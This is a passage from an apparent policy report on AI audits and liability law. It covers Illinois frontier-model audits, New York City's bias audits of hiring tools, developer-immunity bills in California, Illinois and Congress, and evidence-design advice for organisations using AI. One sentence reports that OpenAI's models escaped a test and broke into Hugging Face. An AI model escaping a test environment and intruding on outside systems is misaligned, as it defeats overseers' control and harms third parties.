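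The law requires the auditor to describe how far the developer complies, recommend improvements and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. This last requirement addresses a problem raised by the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, in which the two sides disagree about who at OpenAI could decide to call the police. The auditor must also have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials.

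A clean result would be evidence that the developer kept to its framework, but the framework could be weak. Suppose one company promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons before every release, and another promises to do so "where appropriate". The first tests eleven of its twelve models and the second tests three. The auditor may report a violation at the first company and none at the second. A buyer who compared only the auditors' conclusions would then choose the company that tested less, and a developer that wanted a clean result would have a reason to promise less.

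The law makes developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can read the promise alongside the result. The auditor could also point out a weak promise in its recommendations, although the law describes these as advice on how to ensure compliance. But DeepDelver's experience suggests that many readers will look only at the conclusion. Journalists and rival companies will probably examine a frontier developer's audit more closely than most buyers examine a supplier's SOC 2 report.

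An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. Between February and November 2026, LiteLLM (2026) announced support for 12 new Claude models from Anthropic alone. If releases continue at that pace, a customer who reads an audit report six months after the period it covers may be using a model that the auditor never saw. The report would still be useful evidence about the company's habits, which may be the best evidence an outsider can get about a new model.

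The developer, not the auditor, redacts the report before it leaves the company. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency receive the redacted version, and the law gives them no explicit right to see the full one. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

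Some redaction is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon should not be published. But an official who reads that the developer passed its biological tests can't tell whether the auditor checked them thoroughly if the description of the checks is redacted. In the Delve case, the descriptions of the tests gave stronger evidence of a problem than any other part of the reports.

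The auditor will also depend on the developer for business, as SOC 2 auditors do. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that do these audits. This could discourage auditors from signing reports without checking, but it would not by itself make a weak framework stronger. Certification matters even more under proposals that would also protect certified developers from lawsuits.

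Audits of this kind can still be useful. Anthropic found the fourth of its security incidents only because it was collecting records for METR's independent investigation. An outside examiner asks for records that employees have no reason to open, and a company that expects such requests has more reason to keep its promises. These benefits depend on the examiner asking for the records, which Delve's auditors allegedly failed to do.

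Six companies may have outside auditors well before the Illinois requirement begins. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire them by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month later. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had hired an independent auditor before anyone had settled the minimum standards for the auditor to check.

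## Yearly bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City has required yearly outside audits of AI hiring software since July 2023. The city's rules specify what the auditor must calculate, and employers must post the results, so there is a public record of how such a law works. People can easily read too much into that record by taking few complaints as a sign that employers comply, a posted audit as a sign that the tool is fair, and a good audit figure as a sign that the hiring is fair.

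### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that employers use to screen people for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed its scope in April 2023. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that bases 60 per cent of its decision on a software score and 40 per cent on an interview is therefore covered, but one that uses the same software and reverses the weights is exempt. Applicants can't tell which of the two they are applying to.

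An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants selected, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 1.00 for men and 0.80 for women.

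The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the counts, rates and ratios, the source of the data, and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but a low ratio does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

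The audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Software like that could score 1.00 for every group in a New York audit.

### Pooling several employers' data

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers use it as follows:

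| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, for women |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 0.91, for men |
| Pooled | 130 of 500 (26%) | 118 of 500 (23.6%) | 0.91, for women |

At employer A, women are selected far less often than men, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about four times in a thousand. But the audit on employer A's website reports an impact ratio of 0.91 for women, because it pools employer A's applicants with those of employer B, where women are selected slightly more often than men. Four-fifths of the applicants in the pool applied to employer B.

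The city's rules allow an employer to rely on other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Employer A therefore only has to hand over its 200 records. In one of the rules' own examples, an employer has three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit of its own, and may still use a pooled audit instead. The rules do not require the auditor to report each employer's results separately.

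A good reason to allow pooling is that ratios from small groups are unreliable. In one of the department's own examples, a tool scores 12 Asian women and puts only three of them above the median, for a ratio of 0.33. Even if the tool treated everyone alike, three or fewer of 12 people would land above the median about 7 per cent of the time, and the same table has 13 other groups that could also have low figures by chance. Pooling makes the figures steadier and suits a vendor who wants to know how the tool does on average.

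Pooling data across employers can also create a gap that exists at no single employer. Suppose one employer selects half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, and another selects a fifth of each. If 300 men and 100 women apply to the first, and 100 men and 300 women apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42.5 per cent for men and 27.5 per cent for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.65, although it is 1.00 at each employer.

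The rules are stricter about test data, meaning any data that does not come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on it only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain how the test data was produced. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. About one report in six used test data. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator. With enough applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1.00, whatever the real tool does.

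### What the posted audits leave open

The rules leave much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also had trouble with the definition of the impact ratio. They are supposed to compare each group with the one selected at the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained at least one that did.

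Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Some of this information was missing in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true rate for women is 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.60.

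Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.80 in the worst case. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead divided them among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Because these are limits on what the true ratios could be, they show that many of the good ratios are less certain than they look, but not that the tools were biased.

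An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, such as a group of 99 people among 5,000 applicants. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio, but few job seekers would know to do this. The omissions mostly affect Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

When a tool gives scores, the audit may not measure how the employer uses those scores. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

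Companies have described their audits in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

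### A fair ratio and fair hiring

A sound audit of one employer's own data still covers only one step in hiring. A large company may screen CVs with one tool and score video interviews with another, then have a manager choose among the remaining candidates. If both tools have a ratio of 0.85 for the same group, each is above the four-fifths mark, but the combined ratio is 0.72. The manager's choices may widen or narrow the gap, and no auditor has to examine them.

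The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A lottery would give every group a ratio close to 1.00 but would be useless to the employer. A tool for warehouse jobs might have a ratio of 0.75 because it correctly checks for a forklift licence that fewer applicants in one group hold. The employer would then have to show that the job needs the licence, which cannot be determined from the selection rates.

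A tool with a low ratio may also be less skewed than the recruiters it replaces. If a company's recruiters select women at 0.60 times the rate for men, replacing them with a tool that has a ratio of 0.75 would reduce the gap. Nobody has to publish the recruiters' ratio, so applicants who would prefer a human reviewer cannot tell whether they would be better off with one.

### Employers that posted nothing

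For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law on posting audits. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Some may also have posted an audit where the students did not find it. The researchers found two audits only after emailing the employers. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers had no way to check.

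The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. The 18 posted audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 employers used one, but 9 per cent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot conclude from a missing audit that it has not.

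Some employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone sue them for discrimination. A federal lawsuit could cost much more than the fines for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144, which come to at most $547,500 a year. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.80 and removed it before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

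Such withholding would make the published ratios look better than the full set. Only nine of the 386 ratios the Cornell team examined were below 0.80. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. In the larger collection, however, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Both findings can be true because a full audit contains 23 ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread across many audits.

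### Few complaints

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post about an audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog. The Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective".

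Part of the problem was the telephone system. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). With so few calls, the percentage is only a rough guide. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question.

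Most potential complaints are probably never made, because applicants must first know that the employer used a covered tool, and the employer's notice is the main way to find out. An employer that neither commissions an audit nor sends a notice is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts a poor audit, even though it violates more of the law's requirements.

Suppose employers use unaudited tools on 10,000 applicants without telling them. If one in 100 finds out, one in ten of those complains, and a quarter of the complaints reach the right office, the department will receive two or three. These proportions are invented, but they show that there could be thousands of violations behind two complaints. There could also be almost none, so the number of complaints is very weak evidence either way.

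The department also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing, and one company may account for several of them. But the comparison is the best available check on the department's reviews, and a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference. The sample also probably favoured the city, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore left out every employer that had posted no audit.

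The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those were the most direct ways to find out whether the low number of complaints meant that employers were complying.

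Sources disagree about how much the law itself limits enforcement. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the department could search for violations without a change in the law.

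WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in The Chief in October, reports that Levine's strategy for AI includes a strong emphasis on enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public yet, and much of Levine's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions.

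### What publication achieved

The best defence of the law is that it created information that did not exist before. Without it, federal regulators would usually learn a tool's selection rates only by pursuing a discrimination complaint, and researchers would seldom see them. Gerchick and colleagues found the random test scores and the missing demographic data only because employers had to publish something. The low ratios they found are especially informative, because companies have little reason to publish unflattering figures unless the law requires it.

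The law also seems to have changed some employers' behaviour. One told the Cornell team that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others avoided the tools even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues expect the law to work mainly by making employers measure their tools and consider whether they need them. Whether applicants benefit depends on what employers use instead, and nobody is collecting that information.

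Job seekers, whom the law was meant to help, have gained much less. The students often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports contained enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Researchers have done better, but Gerchick's team needed hundreds of hours to find and process the audits. Some employers had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one is lost unless someone saved a copy. In a planning document, New York City (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard auditing process and no central public place for the reports.

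The defence therefore justifies publishing the ratios, but not concluding from them that hiring is fair. They are more useful for finding tools that need investigation than for ruling out problems in the rest. Some of the gaps would be easy to close. An employer that has used a tool and relies on a pooled audit must already give the auditor its own records, so the city could require the employer to post its own counts beside the pooled ones. Employer A's website would then show 0.60 as well as 0.91.

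## Legal immunity for AI developers and what it says about safety

New York's hiring law leaves job applicants free to sue for discrimination, whatever an employer's audit found. Bills proposed in California, Illinois and the US Senate in 2025 and 2026 would instead have protected AI developers from lawsuits if they held a certificate or published certain documents. None appears to have become law.

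People may take a developer's legal immunity as a sign that its product is safe, or conclude that the product has harmed nobody because no court has ruled against the developer.

Lawmakers often grant protection from lawsuits for reasons other than a product's safety. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines, mainly because the cost of lawsuits was driving companies out of the market. It also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines, so it clearly expected some injuries. The evidence that the vaccines were very safe came from medical studies, not from the makers' legal protection. An absence of court judgments against a product is even weaker evidence of safety, because if courts must dismiss every claim, there will be no judgments whether the product has injured nobody or 400 people.

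### Immunity, defences and presumptions

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian, and she sues its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She has an email in which an engineer warned that the robot could not detect people in heavy rain. The legal rule determines how much the email helps her.

| Rule | What the developer has to show | What the email can do |
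|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The law protects it from this kind of claim | Nothing, unless it proves an exception such as recklessness |
| Affirmative defence | A stated fact, such as a valid certificate | Nothing, once the developer has proved that fact |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The same fact | Overturn the presumption |
| Certificate as evidence only | Nothing in particular | Count against the developer, alongside the certificate |

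An affirmative defence differs from immunity mainly in procedure, because the defendant has to raise and prove it. If the defendant only has to prove that a certificate was valid on a certain day, the defence has much the same effect as immunity. A presumption is considerably weaker, since the court still considers whether the developer was careful.

American courts have traditionally treated compliance with a standard as evidence of care, but not as proof. In the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners pointed out that most of their competitors did not supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand's court held them liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a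 useful device.

Courts usually treat safety regulations as a minimum, so a company that complies with them may still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. There are exceptions. For example, the Supreme Court has barred many state-law claims over medical devices that passed the strictest federal review.

### California's SB 813

In the version that a California Senate committee considered in April 2025, SB 813 would have given AI companies an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if they could show that the AI system held a certificate when the injury happened. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have issued the certificates to developers that exercised "heightened care". The defence would have covered ordinary negligence and recklessness, but not intentional misconduct.

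The California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), shows how far the defence could reach. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the developer or the company that ran the cars.

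The bill largely left certifiers to oversee developers' conduct after release. Each certifier had to submit a plan that covered incident reports, how large an update would require a new certificate, and what to do about developers that stopped complying. The attorney general could not modify these plans and had to designate at least one certifier. A certifier had to withdraw the certificate from a system that no longer met its requirements, but the defence remained available until the certifier did so.

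Suppose a certifier learns of a fault in an AI system in March and withdraws the certificate on 1 May. The fault injures one person on 30 April and another on 2 May. Only the second person can overcome the defence, although the system was equally dangerous on both days.

At the hearing stage, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which only developers could use. By January 2026 the presumption was also gone, and the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the certifiers' duties but no protection from lawsuits. The final bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

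The governor signed SB 813 in September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the new system as voluntary. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for the auditors, now called independent verification organisations, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

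This is close to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. It may also help plaintiffs, because it applies to audits with bad results too. If an auditor reported a weakness and the developer ignored it, the plaintiff's lawyer will want the court to see the report.

### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3444, would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that occurred without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

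To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, publish a report on its tests at release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that this was an unusually low standard. Companies that carry out highly dangerous activities are typically liable for the harm they cause even if they were not at fault.

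The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model and respond to signs of critical harm. But the bill required the developer to follow the protocol only before release. A developer that promised monthly checks and then skipped them would have kept its protection, unless a court found that skipping them was reckless. The bill also did not require the protocol or the report for a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

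A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to require the developer to give the agency access to its models for research, help evaluate them and let the government release information about models that were already public. It did not have to require a good result, so it would still count as compliance even if the agency found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon. The European option was more demanding, because the EU's code of practice includes monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

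The agreement shows only that the government can examine the models. Supporters could argue that this access is valuable because government experts may find dangers that a company missed. But under the bill, the agreement would have counted in place of evidence that the developer had dealt with what the government found.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows the bill still in committee at the end of March 2026, with a deadline of 24 April. It does not appear to have advanced since. Illinois did adopt a different law on frontier developers, which requires yearly audits. The governor signed it in July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

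### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* would give an AI developer legal immunity when its product makes an error while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The client could still sue the professional. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures.

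These documents are meant to let professionals judge when to rely on the product. They would be more informative than most of what developers must now publish. A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444, by contrast, let developers redact trade secrets and proprietary information without giving reasons.

The bill requires model cards to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". *The T.J. Hooper* is a warning against this kind of standard. If every developer tests its medical software only on adults, a card based on the same tests might meet the standard, but a doctor who treats children would learn little from it.

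After release, the developer would have 30 days to update its documents whenever it issued a new version or discovered a new and material kind of failure. If it missed the deadline and the missing information caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product sometimes recommends ten times the right dose for infants. It adds a warning on 25 March but doesn't fix the fault. In April, a doctor who has not seen the warning follows the advice and injures a child. The developer has met its duty to update, so the parents would have to show that leaving the fault unfixed was reckless.

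Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still showed it there in July 2026, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

| Bill | What a court could check | What it was meant to indicate | Conduct required after release |
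|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, April 2025 version | A certificate valid on the day of the injury | Heightened care | Whatever the certifier's plan demanded |
| SB 3444 | A published protocol, followed before release, and a report | Careful management of catastrophic risks | None beyond avoiding intentional or reckless harm, unless the developer chose the European option |
| RISE Act | Published documents about the product | Professionals know when to rely on it | Keep the documents up to date |

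### OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions

In August 2025, before the Illinois bill existed, OpenAI asked California for something like that bill's alternative routes. Its chief global affairs officer wrote to the governor to propose that the state count following federal and international safety frameworks as compliance with its own law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

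In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* quotes a spokesperson saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". That is a good argument for uniform state rules, but these could still hold developers liable for the harm they cause.

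*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked California to strengthen a safety law it had once opposed, after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have changed its mind about liability, since a company can want both stricter safety duties and protection from lawsuits.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. The company's head of state and local government relations told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the immunity in the bill, which applied only to critical harms and excluded reckless and intentional conduct. But a developer whose carelessness caused a critical harm could have paid nothing.

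Anthropic's views on testing have also become firmer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a 2024 statement in which the company expected the law to eventually require outside testing, but said it was not yet obvious what the tests should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and auditing of the most powerful models, and the power to block or reverse their release if they fall short. In the passages the committee quotes, he does not propose protecting developers from lawsuits if their models pass.

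### Can immunity buy safety?

Supporters see legal protection as a way to reward developers for care that the law does not otherwise require. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wanted companies to volunteer for a higher standard in return for less legal risk. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that the result would be "a system of less risk than the industry standard". A group of academics and civil society experts supporting the bill argued that independent experts could also update standards faster than a government agency. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become one of the certifiers.

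The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objects that immunity removes developers' main financial reason to be careful. Once certified, a developer would have little reason to do more than the certifier required, and certifiers competing for developers' business might lower their standards. The analysis adds that a certificate could be worth having just because customers trust it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $0.5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2 to 1 per cent. On average, it prevents $1 million of harm a year. A developer that has to pay for every accident saves that $1 million, so it has good reason to adopt the measure. An immune developer saves nothing in damages, so it will adopt the measure only if the certifier requires it or if it has another motive, such as protecting its reputation.

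In practice, developers rarely pay for all the harm they cause. Victims may not know that AI was involved, may be unable to prove negligence, or may settle for too little. If they recover 40 per cent of their losses on average, the measure saves the developer only $0.4 million, less than the measure costs. A certifier that required the measure could then improve on the ordinary law.

| Legal position | Measure adopted? | Average yearly harm | Part of it that victims bear |
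|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | Yes | $1 million | None |
| Developer pays for 40% of harm | No | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Immunity, and the certifier demands the measure | Yes | $1 million | $1 million |
| Immunity, and the certifier does not demand it | No | $2 million | $2 million |

Without a certificate, the developer in the second row expects to pay $0.8 million a year in damages. It would therefore accept the measure and pay a certifier up to $0.3 million for immunity. Victims as a group would bear $1 million of losses instead of $1.2 million, but anyone still injured would get no compensation. If the certifier overlooked the measure, victims would be much worse off than under the ordinary law.

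The supporters' argument therefore holds only if a competent certifier keeps demanding the right measures. SB 813 at least provided for a certifier. Under SB 3444 the developer wrote its own protocol, and under the RISE Act it would only have to publish documents. Neither bill would make a developer adopt the measure in the example.

A presumption of care would leave developers with more reason to prevent harm. If victims could often produce evidence of carelessness, so that certified developers still had to pay for 70 per cent of the harm, the measure would be worth $0.7 million to them and they would still adopt it.

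Liability is least effective against the largest disasters. A developer with $300 million in assets cannot pay for $5 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that damage. This is a good argument for requiring tests or insurance in addition to liability, but not for removing liability.

California will now be a test of whether developers volunteer for audits without a legal defence in return. TechNet, a trade association, complained in January 2026 that the revised SB 813 "lacks clear incentives". It had also opposed the version with the defence, so its complaint is weak evidence that the defence would have won its support. But if few developers have hired a verification organisation some years after 2028, Fathom's original argument will look stronger.

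### What lawsuits reveal

Lawsuits also produce information. Before an American civil trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a stage called discovery. If the defendant has immunity, a judge may dismiss the case before discovery begins. Under SB 813's original defence, a developer could have shown the court its certificate, and the plaintiff might never have seen the engineer's email about the delivery robot.

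A presumption is less likely to have this effect, because plaintiffs need evidence of carelessness to overturn it, and judges normally let them look for that evidence. Exceptions for recklessness help less than they seem to, because plaintiffs often have to allege specific facts before they can see a company's records, and the facts that would show recklessness are usually in those records.

Immunity can also discourage companies from collecting evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis warns that businesses using a certified system would have a reason not to examine its dangers, because it would be hard to prove that a company that never looked had caused harm intentionally. The certifier would then receive fewer reports of problems, so the certificate would become less reliable.

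The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge attack have already produced detailed and conflicting accounts of who at OpenAI decided not to call the police. If the cases continue, lawyers can ask for the internal messages and question the people involved. Immunity that ended the cases at the start would leave the public with only what OpenAI chose to disclose and what journalists could find out.

However, lawsuits are an unreliable source of information. Complaints contain one side's allegations, many cases end in confidential settlements, and judges often keep company documents secret. Lawsuits also provide information only after someone has been hurt. The RISE Act would make developers publish a product's hidden instructions before anyone used the product, which could prevent some injuries. The original SB 813 would have required certifiers to collect incident reports, publish some of what they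 learned and keep their records for ten years.

People can therefore still learn about incidents when developers have legal immunity. But a general summary of incidents is a poor substitute for the email about the robot, which would be evidence in court that the developer knew about the danger. Lawmakers who want to bar lawsuits could require developers to report every serious injury to an agency that can demand documents like that email.

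### Proposals to widen liability

Other proposals would make it easier to win damages from AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic was supporting a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which, according to Munis, would hold developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. It would also set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would therefore produce evidence about safety as well as give developers a reason to be careful.

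H.B. 5044, another Illinois bill, would treat chatbots as products and allow strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. The bill draws on a model bill from EPIC, a privacy group that testified in favour of H.B. 5044 in May (EPIC, 2026).

In the example, strict liability would give the developer the full $1 million incentive to adopt the measure, if victims could identify the cause and the company could pay. Victims also would not have to prove what went on inside the company, although they would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

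The drawback of liability is that developers pay for the harm their products do but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents ten deaths a year and causes one. If its developer must pay $10 million for that death and earns $5 million a year from the product, it will probably withdraw it, and nine more people will die each year. A related argument, in the RISE Act's findings, is that uncertainty about liability slows the use of helpful AI in medicine and other professions. A narrower protection might keep such a chatbot available, especially if paired with a compensation fund like the one for vaccines.

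Changes in liability law also affect how people should read court statistics. If Illinois adopted strict liability and judgments against chatbot companies doubled the following year, the chatbots might be no more dangerous than before, because people with the same injuries would be winning cases they used to lose.

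## How to design systems that keep proxy and property apart

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. An organisation that uses AI can act earlier, by finding out how far its evidence supports its decisions. Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies. Its managers have a pass rate from an automatic grader, privacy test results with no failures, and a certificate sent by the supplier. They need to know what they can conclude from each of these, and when that conclusion stops being true.

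### Record why each piece of evidence counts

The insurer can start by writing a short record for each piece of evidence. It should do this before the results arrive, because a good result makes it easy to believe that the test measures the right thing.

| Entry | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot answers at least 85 per cent of customers' questions correctly |
| Property | An experienced claims handler would accept the answer as correct |
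| Proxy | The grader, a second language model, passes the answer |
| Reason for linking them | The grader receives the text of the policy and agreed with claims handlers in an earlier trial |
| What would end its validity | A new chatbot or grader, new policy wording, or a different kind of customer |

Colleagues can challenge the reason for linking the proxy to the property if it is written down. For example, a claims handler might point out that the earlier trial covered only car insurance. The last entry records when staff should repeat the check.

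Published test results rarely come with this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. Some developers may keep better records privately, but a buyer can't check those.

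### Assurance cases and the Nimrod aircraft

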